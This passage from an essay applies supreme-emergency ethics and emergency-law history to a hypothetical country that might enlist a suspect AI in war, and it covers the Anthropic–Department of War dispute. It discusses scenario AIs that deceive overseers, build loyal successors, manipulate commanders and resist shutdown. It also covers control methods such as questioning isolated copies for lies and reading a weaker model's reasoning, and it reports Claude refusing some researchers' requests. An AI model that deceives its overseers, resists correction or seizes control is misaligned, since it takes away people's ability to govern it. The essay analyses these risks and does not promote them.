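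A joint committee of company and government representatives hears both sides. The worried researchers say that Agent-4 may be misaligned, that the whole project depends on it, and that there is a serious chance of an AI takeover. Their opponents say the evidence is inconclusive and slowing down would give away America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. Both options seem extreme and unlikely to them. The chief executive suggests more safety training and closer monitoring, so that work can continue at almost full speed.

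In one of the two endings, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The extra training removes the warning signs but doesn't fix the underlying problem. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4. China, now three months behind and frightened, offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause, and OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" By the end of 2027, people have probably lost their last plausible chance of controlling their own future.

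Agent-4 is treacherous because the story was written that way, so the story is no evidence that a real system in its position would be. It is more useful as an example of how people convince themselves that something is necessary. Nobody was about to massacre Americans, so the committee was far from a supreme emergency. It considered two alternatives and dismissed both without trying either. When China asked for a pause, the treaty became a real option, and the leaders changed their reason for continuing. British leaders did something similar after 1942, when they expanded the bombing of cities even though the danger that had justified it had receded.

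### Surrender, allies, delay and a weaker AI

A's cabinet has better reasons than OpenBrain's committee, but it should also look harder at the alternatives. Surrender is the least promising one, because B kills people in the territory it takes. A could still give up the land and evacuate as many people as it can. Primoratz rightly counts the expulsion of a people as a moral disaster, but refugees can keep a community alive, and some return home.

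Evacuation requires neighbours to open their borders, and rescue requires another country's army to intervene. Both happened in 1971, when the Pakistani army was killing civilians on a huge scale in what is now Bangladesh. About ten million people fled to India. India went to war in December, and the Pakistani forces in the east surrendered within two weeks. But the killing had begun in March, and A cannot wait eight months for rescue.

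A can tell its neighbours that it is thinking of releasing an AI it can't trust. This would sound like blackmail, and it would be blackmail if A were bluffing to get troops from them. But if the plan is real, they need to know, and they might well prefer sending an army or taking in refugees to living with the risk. If A never gave them that choice, it could not claim to have run out of options.

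Delay is a better option in a race than in a war. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race to build superintelligence or pause. The outcome for a state is a safe win, a safe loss, in which its rival wins but nobody loses control of the technology, or a catastrophe that ruins everyone. If the catastrophe is bad enough compared with a safe loss, pausing is in a state's own interest. In some versions of the model, both sides would prefer a joint pause to a joint race, and only the fear that the other will keep racing stops them. The paper is a preprint and its results depend on the values a reader puts in, but it makes OpenBrain's refusal look worse, because a rival who offers concessions for a pause has done much to remove that fear.

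Losing the war is not a safe option for A. A can put off the decision only until the last day the AI's attack could still stop B, and people in the towns B takes before then will suffer because of the delay. But A has perhaps two weeks, which it could use to ask for help and run better tests on the AI.

The other ending of *AI 2027*, in which the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, suggests one such test. Researchers stop the copies of Agent-4 from communicating with one another and ask each the same detailed questions about its past work. Because the copies can't agree on a story, their lies contradict each other. A loyal system would pass this test more easily than a lying one, so the result could change the engineers' odds, unlike the trials on B's replica network.

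After the company shuts Agent-4 down, it builds a weaker system called Safer-1, which speeds up research about 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. Safer-1 is also misaligned, but its developers can read its reasoning and would notice it plotting. The company loses its lead by switching.

A may have an older model of this sort, one that its engineers can supervise. Suppose it would cut the chance of defeat from 90 per cent to 60, while the suspect AI would cut it to 30. Necessity requires A to compare the suspect AI with the best safer option, rather than with doing nothing, which is the comparison advocates of the plan will want to make. The suspect AI then lowers the chance of defeat by only 30 percentage points more than the older model would. On the earlier figures, in which losing control is a hundred times as bad as defeat, the highest chance of losing control that A could accept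 falls from 0.6 per cent to 0.3.

So premise 3 is doubtful but not hopeless. A could test it by asking its neighbours for help, questioning isolated copies of the AI and finding out what its older systems can do. If all that failed, A could honestly say that it had no other option.

### Whether the remedy endangers what it is meant to save

Walzer lets a community break the rules to preserve its common life. A's plan might end that life by giving control of the country's army to an AI that never gives it back. In that case, A's reason for breaking the rules would also be a reason against breaking them in this way. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, make a similar objection to racing for military dominance through AI. They warn that the winner could be "not … any state, but … the AIs themselves".

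The objection is too strong if it means that a country may never risk its self-government to save it. In late May 1940 some British ministers wanted to find out what peace terms Hitler might offer. The war cabinet decided to fight on, although this risked invasion and the loss of everything a negotiated peace might have saved. The gamble was not self-defeating, because Britain's leaders had reason to think that a deal with Hitler would end the country's independence anyway. A needs to show that enlisting the AI would make the loss of its self-government less likely overall.

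Roussel and colleagues score a safe win as 1 and give a catastrophe a negative score. Similarly, let victory count as 1 for A, defeat as 0, and losing control of the AI as −L, where L measures how much worse than defeat losing control would be. If p is the chance of losing control, A does better by enlisting the AI when (1 − p) × 0.7 − p × L is greater than 0.1, A's score if it refuses.

| How much worse than defeat it is to lose control (L) | Highest chance of losing control that A could accept |
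| --- | --- |
| 0 (no worse than defeat) | 86 per cent |
| 1 (as far below defeat as defeat is below victory) | 35 per cent |
| 10 | 5.6 per cent |
| 99 (the earlier figures) | 0.6 per cent |

The first row gives the best reply to the self-defeat objection. If B is going to exterminate A's people, A's community is about to end anyway, and rule by an AI can hardly be worse for it. A can therefore rationally take an enormous risk.

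But even an almost defeated people has something to lose. Some of A's people live abroad, others would escape, and the survivors might rebuild their community, perhaps even in its old home once B's government had fallen. An AI that took power everywhere could end that possibility too. If L were only 0.25 for this reason, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 86 per cent to 63 per cent. That is still high, so I think the self-defeat objection fails if A's people are the only ones who count.

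They aren't. For everybody outside A, its defeat is what Roussel and colleagues would call a safe loss. People in D, the country across the ocean, would be horrified by the massacre but would survive. They have as much to lose from an uncontrolled AI as people in A do, but they would keep it if A were defeated. The last row of the table is closer to their situation, and the gamble that is sensible for A at 86 per cent is indefensible for the world at 1 per cent.

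Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. A person may decide that she would rather die than live under communism, but a government that reasons this way about an AI which might kill everyone is also speaking for people who would much rather live under communism. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to keep the risk close to Compton's limit of three in a million. The 0.6 per cent that A could accept on the earlier figures is 2,000 times as high.

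A's leaders might answer that more than their own survival is at stake, because a world in which B gets away with extermination is more dangerous for everyone. This makes a better case to the outsiders, but it also brings back the self-defeat objection. A would now be risking the safety of all peoples in order to protect it, so premise 4 would probably be false. A's leaders can keep premise 4 by saying that they are saving only A, but then they have little to say to the people of D.

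### Whether the permission can end with the emergency

Walzer's exemption lapses when the danger does, so A must be able to take back what it gives the AI. The 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines sets a similar rule for a much simpler weapon. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a free-floating mine must become harmless within an hour after the people who laid it lose control of it. Until then, the mine endangers only ships that hit it.

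A could try to build something similar. The AI's access to A's networks could expire every night unless two officials renewed it by hand. Before granting that access, A could cut the AI off for a day and check that A's troops could still talk to one another. If they couldn't, the cabinet would at least know in advance that it couldn't withdraw the access later.

Unlike a mine, though, an AI may try to avoid being disarmed. Rendall and colleagues describe a trap in which people fear that an AI will gain the upper hand and the AI expects them to shut it down. Each side may then have a reason to strike first, even if both would rather cooperate. If a government promises to switch the AI off on the day the war ends, the AI knows roughly when to act and has a reason to keep the war going. In the first ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-5 convinces American commanders that China is building terrifying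 new weapons and offers to design a defence, while China's AIs make the same argument in Beijing. A government that learns about the enemy mainly from its AI can't easily tell when the emergency is over.

The permission might not end, even without treachery. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a gradual loss of control in which every step is reasonable. An army adopts AI because its rivals have, its officers forget how to work without it, and switching it off would do more and more damage until nobody dares to, just as nobody could now switch off a country's electricity. After a victory over B, A's generals would say that B might recover or that another country was enlisting an AI of its own, and they might be right. British ministers could have stopped bombing cities in 1942 without making Britain any easier to invade, but A might have to disarm itself to end its emergency measure.

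Writers about such scenarios disagree over how easy it would be to shut the AI down. In the slower ending of *AI 2027*, researchers get enough evidence against Agent-4 and simply shut it down. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up on the AI Futures blog, explores what might happen if Agent-4 resisted instead. Neither version is evidence about A's system, but a cabinet that assumed shutdown would be easy would be taking for granted what it most needed to know.

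A might be able to end the permission on its own networks if its army had rehearsed without the AI and had its own sources of information about B. It can't do so beyond those networks, because the plan needs the AI to be free to act on other people's computers, and after a few days A can't check whether the AI has left copies behind. As it stands, the plan therefore fails Walzer's time limit. A's engineers could carry out the attack themselves, as in the cautious version, but that takes two months.

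### When the AI is the emergency

Some people would reverse the argument and say that the dangerous AI is itself the supreme emergency. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has warned for many years that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, came close to saying this in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a 2023 article for *Time*. He wanted governments to shut down every large cluster of AI chips, including military ones, and to track every AI chip sold. If a country outside the agreement started to build a cluster, he wrote, other countries should fear war with it less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He ranked preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange.

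The same five premises apply when the emergency is a research project and the forbidden measure is an attack on a country that has attacked nobody. The attackers would have to show that bombing was necessary and would work, that it would not cause the kind of disaster it was meant to prevent, and that they were entitled to impose the risk of nuclear war on everyone else.

Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objects that Yudkowsky asks people to fear a hypothetical danger more than the nuclear war his plan would be likely to cause. This is only half fair, since a nuclear war over a data centre is also hypothetical, and Yudkowsky could say that it would leave survivors. But the objection does identify the weak point, which is how little he would need to prove if he relied on arithmetic. Suppose an air strike on a data centre had a 5 per cent chance of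 starting a nuclear war that killed a billion people, which is 50 million expected deaths. Anyone who thought the data centre had more than about a 0.6 per cent chance of leading to the death of all 8 billion people alive would then favour the strike. Plenty of people could persuade themselves that the chance was that high, and only one government would need to act on that belief.

Walzer's other conditions are much harder to meet. He says preventive war makes people uneasy because a country has the right to fight only once somebody threatens it. He looks for an intention to injure, active preparation that makes the intention dangerous, and a risk that would grow greatly with waiting. A country training a large AI model usually doesn't intend to injure anyone. Its project could still become a supreme emergency of the kind Sandin discusses, with no enemy behind it, but a half-built data centre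 is not an imminent danger. A project in which AI systems were already designing their own successors faster than anyone could follow might be an imminent danger, if the rest of the world had good evidence of it.

Hendrycks and colleagues want to rely on threats rather than a treaty. They think a voluntary moratorium would fail because armies want exactly the capabilities it would restrict. They expect countries to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI, by methods ranging from covertly spoiling a training run to attacking data centres, and they call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They argue that such a bid threatens other countries whether it succeeds or its makers lose control of the AI. They want governments to build data centres far from cities and to say clearly in advance how they would escalate.

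Most of this doesn't need an emergency exemption. Spoiling a training run kills nobody, and bombing a remote data centre might kill nobody if the attacker gave the staff a day's warning. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threatening missile strikes alone, which they think would be dangerously unstable. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and they think leaders might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself.

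The reversed argument bears on A's own plan. Suppose D's spies discover that A will release its AI on Friday. D then faces a close and possibly enormous danger that it did nothing to cause. But if D bombs A's data centre on Thursday, it probably condemns A's people to be massacred. If D's bombers can reach the data centre, they can probably reach B's army too, so D should first use them against B, or promise A to do so in exchange for keeping the AI locked up. D could consider striking the data centre only if it had made a serious offer of that sort and A had refused.

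B could make the same claim as D. Waldron asks what follows if the other side in a war may also appeal to supreme emergency. This case is an ugly example, since B would be bombing A's last defence in the name of humanity. B's claim is bad because B could remove the danger at any moment by ending the massacres. But a neutral government might still help B destroy the data centre if it feared the AI more than it pitied A's people.

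### Verdicts on country A's plan

The verdicts below are inferences from each view's general claims, and they apply to the full plan. The absolutist verdict is the least certain, because A would not be aiming to kill anyone innocent. Orend's verdict assumes that A has no safer AI or willing ally left.

| View | May A go ahead? | What would change the verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absolutism | Possibly, since A does not aim at civilians, but not if its leaders ignored the test reports | Proof that they had removed every permission they could |
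| Dirty hands, in Walzer's later version | No, because the permission can't end with the emergency | A reliable way to withdraw the AI's authority everywhere; the leaders would then be right to act and still guilty |
| Orend's moral tragedy | It would be wrong, and if nothing else could stop B, refusing would be wrong too | A safer option, which A would then have to take |
| Threshold deontology | No, because the threshold rises with the number of people endangered | Good evidence that the risk to outsiders was tiny |
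| Lesser-evil views, with a 3-to-15 range as in the trolley example | Not while the chance of losing control may be above 0.2 per cent | A chance known to be lower; below 0.04 per cent, A would have to accept |
| Lesser-evil views, with Frowe's duty to minimise harm | No, unless the chance is below the threshold, and then A must | Any evidence that moved the chance across the threshold |

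## Who may judge that an emergency is supreme

All these verdicts on country A's plan assume that B means to exterminate A's people, that nothing safer will stop B, and that the chance of losing control of the AI is above or below some figure. In a real war, A's cabinet would have to establish those facts. But a finding of supreme emergency frees the same ministers to do things for which they might otherwise go to prison. It also makes their earlier failures easier to forgive, since with the enemy three weeks from the capital, few people will ask why they neglected the air defences.

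Deciding who should judge means asking who knows enough to get the answer right, who has the authority to decide for the people affected, and who will answer for a mistake. In A these are different people. The engineers know the AI best, but nobody elected them. The cabinet has authority over A's citizens but not over the people of country D, across the ocean. If the AI escaped, A's ministers could answer for it by resigning, but that would not help anyone in D.

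Even honest leaders would often declare a supreme emergency wrongly, because real ones are rare. Suppose one crisis in a hundred is real, and leaders recognise 95 per cent of the real ones but also see a supreme emergency in 10 per cent of the others. Out of 10,000 crises, they would declare 95 real emergencies and 990 false ones, so only about one declaration in eleven would be right. If a second, independent judge of the same accuracy had to agree, the two would declare about 90 real emergencies and 99 false ones, so nearly half would be right. But about ten real emergencies in a hundred would go undeclared, instead of five. These figures are invented, but a second opinion helps in this way whenever false alarms greatly outnumber real dangers.

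Having a second body judge the emergency helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. A parliamentary committee that reads the cabinet's summary of the intelligence will mostly repeat the cabinet's errors. If the summary drew on the AI's reports, both bodies would be relying on the system they were supposed to judge. The committee would have to question the engineers itself and get its own reports from the front.

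### Locke, Schmitt and Walzer on the leader who decides

John Locke thought that a ruler must sometimes act for the public good without the law's permission, or even against the law, and he called this power prerogative. One of his examples in the *Second Treatise* is pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading. He said that no judge on earth can decide whether a ruler has used the power well. The people can only "appeal to heaven", by which he meant armed resistance, and he expected them to put up with a lot before they tried it.

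The owner of the house can complain and ask for a new one. Locke's remedy also works fairly well against a king, who needs soldiers and tax collectors to obey him. It would be much weaker against A's cabinet. By the time A's people wanted to resist, an AI might control the army's communications, and the people of D could not rise up against a government that isn't theirs. Locke also warned that the reigns of good princes had been "most dangerous to the liberties of their people", because worse successors claimed the same powers as a right. If A's decent prime minister enlisted a suspect AI to stop a massacre, a later prime minister could cite her example to justify using one to win a border dispute.

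Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi party in 1933, opened his *Political Theology* (1922) with the sentence "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." He argued that no law can describe every emergency in advance, so somebody has to decide when the ordinary law no longer applies, and that whoever makes this decision is the sovereign, whatever the constitution says.

This is hard to dispute as a description, because no constitution could have foreseen everything A's leaders now face. But a decision can be final and still mistaken, like a referee's. Schmitt's account also makes it hard to say that a leader has invented an emergency. In February 1933, the day after a fire in the German parliament building, President Hindenburg used the constitution's emergency article to sign a decree suspending civil liberties. Hitler's government had presented the fire as the start of a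 communist uprising. No independent body tested that claim, and the decree stayed in force until 1945.

The Romans had a better arrangement. In a crisis the Senate would advise one of the consuls to name a dictator, normally someone other than himself, who held office for no more than six months. In 1948 the American political scientist Clinton Rossiter drew from this a general rule that those who decide to create emergency powers should never be the ones who hold them. A could follow it by letting parliament decide whether there is an emergency and putting officials outside the cabinet in control of the AI's access. The Roman arrangement lasted only while generals respected it. In 82 BC Sulla, who had just won a civil war, became dictator with no time limit.

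Walzer leaves the judgment to well-advised political leaders, because they act on the community's behalf. Calo points out that Walzer does not make necessity part of the law or let it protect a leader from punishment, and thinks that doing either would make a tragedy look ordinary. Judge Posner would go further and trust officials to recognise a moral duty higher than their legal one. Walzer's position is safer because, at least in theory, his leader can still be punished for being wrong. But he expects the state to punish her only rarely, so in practice her conscience is the check on her.

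A leader's willingness to take advice may achieve little, as the bombing of Germany shows. The Butt Report, written by a civil servant outside Bomber Command, was the kind of check that Walzer's leader ought to want. The government could have concluded from it that the bombing wasn't working, but it chose larger targets instead.

### Breaking the law openly

In a 2003 article, the legal scholar Oren Gross proposed that officials who believe obeying the law would lead to catastrophe may break it, provided that they say publicly what they have done. The public then judges whether to ratify the act, for example by pardoning or re-electing the officials, or to reject it and let the courts deal with them. Gross would rather have an official break a good law than have parliament stretch it, because the stretched law would remain after the crisis. He also thinks that officials will hesitate to break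 the law if they can't be sure of forgiveness.

Abraham Lincoln did something close to this in 1861, at the start of the American Civil War. He enlarged the army and navy without Congress's authority, then told Congress in July that he had taken these measures, "whether strictly legal or not", trusting it to ratify them. Congress ratified them in August.

Gross's model deals better than Locke's with who bears the consequences of a mistake, but it depends heavily on who does the ratifying. On 30 June 1934 Hitler had dozens of rivals and former allies murdered. Three days later his cabinet passed a law declaring the killings legal as an act of state self-defence, so the people who had committed the crime also forgave it. Even in a democracy, the voters who judge a wartime leader are mostly the ones she saved, and the people she harmed may live abroad. If A's plan worked, A's voters would soon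 forgive its cabinet.

The model also works only if the public can judge the act in time. Gross allows officials to disclose later if they must, but voters' disapproval would not bring back an AI that has escaped. Orend's rule that a country should declare its plans publicly would offer more protection if A could follow it without warning B.

Lawyers who wrote about torture after 2001 proposed other judges of an emergency. In Calo's survey, John Parry and Welsh White would keep torture illegal but let an official argue necessity at her trial, so a court would decide afterwards. Alan Dershowitz would have officials apply for a warrant first. Many people find the warrant more disturbing because it makes torture a routine part of the law. For A's plan, though, a decision in advance is much better, because a court can punish a minister for losing control of an AI but can't restore that control.

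### Ackerman's rising majorities

Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, wanted emergency powers that are easy to start but increasingly hard to extend. Under his 2004 proposal, a president could act alone for a week or two, until Congress could meet. A simple majority could then extend the powers for two months. The next two-month extension would need 60 per cent, the one after that 70 per cent, and every later one 80 per cent. After about half a year, a little over a fifth of the members could therefore end the emergency by voting against an extension. He also wanted the opposition to hold most of the seats on the committees that oversee the powers, so that people with no reason to protect the government would see its evidence. South Africa's constitution has a simpler version of the rising thresholds, requiring a majority for the first extension of a state of emergency and 60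 per cent for later ones.

Panic can produce very large majorities. Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Senate authorised the use of force against those responsible by 98 votes to none and the House of Representatives by 420 to 1, and presidents went on citing that authorisation for more than twenty years. Ackerman would answer that the authorisation had no expiry date. Members would probably have become harder to convince if they had needed to vote again every two months, with a larger majority required each time.

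Ackerman designed the scheme for terrorist attacks, which he distinguished from threats to a country's existence. In A's case B would reach the capital within three weeks, so the cabinet could give the AI authority, use it and win or lose the war by about the time parliament first voted. A scheme that makes emergency measures easy to begin suits only measures that can be reversed, so for the AI, A should probably reverse the order of Ackerman's thresholds and require 80 per cent at the start. If fewer than four-fifths of parliament voted to release the system even with the enemy three weeks away, that would be useful for the cabinet to know.

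At any later vote, legislators would have to rely on reports that the AI had helped to write, so Ackerman's opposition-led committee helps only if it has a source of information that the AI cannot influence.

### How courts have reviewed emergencies

In 1957 the Irish government detained Gerard Lawless, a suspected member of the Irish Republican Army, for five months without trial. The European Court of Human Rights decided his case in 1961, in its first full judgment. Detaining him without bringing him before a judge would ordinarily have breached the European Convention on Human Rights, but Ireland had invoked the clause that lets a government suspend some rights when an emergency threatens the life of the nation.

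The Court said that it, and not the Irish government, had the final authority to decide whether the clause applied. It defined such an emergency as an exceptional crisis that affects the whole population and threatens the organised life of the community. It found that Ireland had met this test because a secret army was operating on Irish territory and across the border, and its attacks had increased alarmingly since the autumn of 1956. Primoratz would certainly not call this a moral disaster. But the Court was judging a power to detain suspects, and a lower standard may be right for a measure that a government can reverse by releasing them.

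In a later case, the European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints before the Court did, showed that outside judges can reject a government's claim of emergency. Army officers seized power in Greece in April 1967 and claimed that a communist takeover was imminent. The Commission heard witnesses, looked for evidence of the takeover and reported in 1969 that the officers had not shown any such emergency. But Greece left the Council of Europe, the body behind the Convention, and the regime stayed in power until 1974.

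The best-known British case concerns Belmarsh prison in London. After the September 2001 attacks, Parliament let the government detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial if it could not deport them. In December 2004 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled by eight to one that this breached the Convention. Most of the judges accepted that there was an emergency. Lord Bingham called that a political question, on which the court should give great weight to the judgment of ministers and Parliament. He deferred to them much less on whether detention was needed. The government left British suspects free, though some were as dangerous as the foreigners, and it let the foreigners go if another country would take them. If it could manage the danger from the British suspects without locking them up, it had not shown that it needed to lock up the others.

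Lord Hoffmann agreed with the result but dissented on whether there was an emergency at all. He accepted that there was credible evidence of plots to kill large numbers of people, but disagreed about what the "life of the nation" means. He wrote that Britain's survival against Hitler had been in doubt, but that Al-Qaeda could not destroy the country's institutions or its existence as a community. The real threat to a people with Britain's traditions, he wrote, "comes not from terrorism but from laws such as these". Seven months later, bombers killed 52 people in London. This is consistent with his view, since he had expected such attacks and denied only that they could end the nation's life.

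His dissent helps separate knowledge from authority. Ministers know more than judges about what terrorists are planning, so judges should usually accept their account of the facts. But that knowledge does not make ministers experts on how bad things must be before a government may suspend its citizens' rights. A court could apply Hoffmann's test to A quite easily, because B is exterminating people and would clearly end the nation's life.

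A's judges would find the remedy harder to assess, and the method in the Belmarsh case would help them more than technical expertise. They could ask whether the cabinet acted as if it believed its own claims. They could check whether it had rationed fuel, evacuated children and asked its neighbours for troops, and whether ministers who considered the AI safe enough to run the army's networks had also let it near their own private communications. If the court found that the cabinet had kept the AI away from anything ministers valued while exposing the rest of the world to it, it would have good reason to refuse.

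Judges may also have too little time. The Belmarsh ruling came three years after Parliament passed the law. British courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament, so the detainees stayed in custody until Parliament replaced the law the following March. But some courts can act within A's three weeks, as an American judge did in 2026 in the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War.

### Speaking for neutral peoples and the unborn

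A court in country A is bound by A's constitution, so even a perfect court could approve the plan only on behalf of A's people. Under the law of treaties, two countries cannot impose obligations on a third without its consent, so it would be strange if one country could impose a risk of disaster on another by a vote of its own parliament.

D's government could consent for D. Governments commit their citizens to serious risks when they join alliances, and accepting the risk from A's AI might be no worse. But an AI that copied itself abroad would endanger every country, and A could hardly ask more than 190 governments in three weeks. If A needed all of them to agree, B or its friends could veto the plan. If A went to the United Nations Security Council, any of the five permanent members could block it. In December 1971, when India was fighting Pakistan over what became Bangladesh, the Soviet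 Union, India's ally, vetoed several resolutions calling for a ceasefire. The council's members were acting as interested parties rather than as judges.

A's leaders could claim that their neighbours would consent if they understood the situation. People make such claims most confidently when they stand to gain. One way to test this claim is to look at what A said when it was safe. Suppose that two years ago another invaded country had considered releasing a suspect AI and A had begged it not to. A's plea would show that A itself, as an outsider, had not accepted such a risk. If A had instead publicly agreed in peacetime that any country facing extermination might take a risk of this size, its claim would be more honest, though D could still reply that it had never agreed to this.

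Future generations can't consent to a government's agreement with an AI. Locke denied that a father's promises can bind his children, and a government's promises to an AI would bind people many generations away. The closest legal model is a guardian, who may agree to dangerous surgery for a child if it is for the child's benefit. A's cabinet could plausibly act as guardian for A's own descendants, most of whom will never be born if B wins. It has no such claim over D's future generations, who will be born whether or not A survives and have nothing to gain from A accepting the AI's help.

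Some governments have appointed someone to speak for the unborn. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who advises public bodies and reviews how they take account of long-term effects but can't veto their decisions. Having a similar commissioner in A's cabinet room would not amount to consent, but she would at least not be under pressure to win that month's battle, and she could insist that someone write down the risk to people outside A before the vote.

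### Whether a faction can judge

If the exemption belongs to peoples rather than states, a faction fighting for a threatened people could need it as badly as A does. But it is much less clear who could decide for the faction.

Two resistance movements faced this question in occupied Yugoslavia in 1941. German forces were shooting up to a hundred civilians for every German soldier killed, and in October they murdered more than two thousand people in the town of Kragujevac. Draža Mihailović, who led the royalist Chetniks, largely held back from attacking the Germans, partly to avoid more reprisals. Josip Broz Tito's communist Partisans kept fighting them. By November the two movements were also fighting each other. Both leaders claimed to act for the same people, but they reached opposite conclusions about how much those people should suffer. Nobody had elected either man, and each wanted to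 rule the country after the war, which gave him a motive unrelated to the villagers.

A faction may know more about a massacre than any foreign government, since its members' families are the victims. But it usually has no opposition, no independent court and no way for its people to dismiss it, so it lacks both the authority to decide and a means of answering for mistakes. Some movements have tried to acquire a little of each. In 2015 the Polisario Front, which wants independence for Western Sahara, formally undertook to apply the Geneva Conventions and their first additional protocol in its conflict with Morocco, using a procedure open to peoples fighting for self-determination. A faction that had accepted the rules in this way, and let outsiders inspect its conduct, would have a better claim to judge when an exception is justified than one that first acknowledged the rules when it wanted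 to break them.

Civil wars raise a further problem because the two sides normally have to share one country afterwards, whereas A's people will live apart from B's. If a faction enlists an AI that takes over the country's networks, it risks its opponents' self-government as well as its own, and it can't claim to represent them.

### Anthropic and the US Department of War

A company seems an even worse judge than a faction, because it represents its owners. But the developer of an AI knows things about the system that no minister knows. In 2026 one developer refused to let the American military use its system for certain purposes, and the dispute went to court. Neither side claimed a supreme emergency in Walzer's sense, but each accused the other of making a decision it had no authority to make.

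Anthropic makes Claude, an AI model that American defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the military permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the Department of War, the government's new name for the Department of Defense, told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

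On 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to protect military systems from sabotage. He also said he could use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

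Hegseth's argument was about authority. He wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", would decide the fate of the armed forces, and that Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, added a safety argument, writing that the department would be operating a black box controlled by a hostile party that might change or disable it in the middle of a war. The government later dropped the claim that Anthropic could reach into a model after delivery and argued instead that the company might supply a sabotaged update. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at a hearing in May the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

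Anthropic argued mostly from its knowledge of what AI can do. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not foresee. In a public statement on 26 February, he accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He said Anthropic had never objected to particular operations but "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

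Marcus (2026) also worried about reliability. In *Code Red for Humanity?*, written just before the deadline, he cited an experiment in which Keith Payne ran several AI models through simulated nuclear crises. The models reportedly used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of cases. A model may act differently in a war game than it would with real missiles, and Marcus has long been a critic of such systems. Still, the experiment is a reason to listen to developers who say that a system isn't ready.

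Michael said in a sworn declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him on 4 December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. This is the part of the quarrel closest to A's situation. If he is right, an officer in a crisis would have had to persuade a company that her crisis was bad enough. That would be a poor arrangement, because the company could not see the secret intelligence, might take too long to answer and would have no authority over the lives at stake. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage limits, which it had no technical means of enforcing.

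### What the courts decided

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because the government had used two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled largely for the company on 27 August. The case in Washington went directly to the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, that court refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case, because it did not want judges managing how the department obtained vital AI "during an active military conflict". On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

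The accounts below of the Washington ruling come from Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) and The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

| Question | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
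| --- | --- | --- |
| Whose sabotage does the statute cover? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes | No, a reasonable fear that the AI will fail to do its job is enough |
| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did it matter that Anthropic had no hearing first? | Yes, and the government had shown no urgency | No, a hearing would not have changed the decision |
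| Had the government considered milder measures? | Nothing in its records showed that it had | It had shown well enough that none would do |

Much as the Belmarsh judges had, Judge Lin asked whether officials had acted as if they believed what they said. Days before calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had talked of declaring it essential. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote "we are very close here". By April the government was discussing how to use Anthropic's newest model, Mythos. Lin concluded that the claim of danger was a pretext.

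The Washington majority asked the narrower question of whether the secretary's fear was reasonable. It pointed to an agency where Claude had refused some researchers' requests, and to the department's evidence that Anthropic had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Judge Lin had read both incidents differently, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, Anthropic had worked to fix the problem, and nobody disputed that Amodei had told the department he had no objection to the operation. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority also thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply altered updates. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Steptoe explains that she thought this statute, like the one in the California case, required malicious intent.

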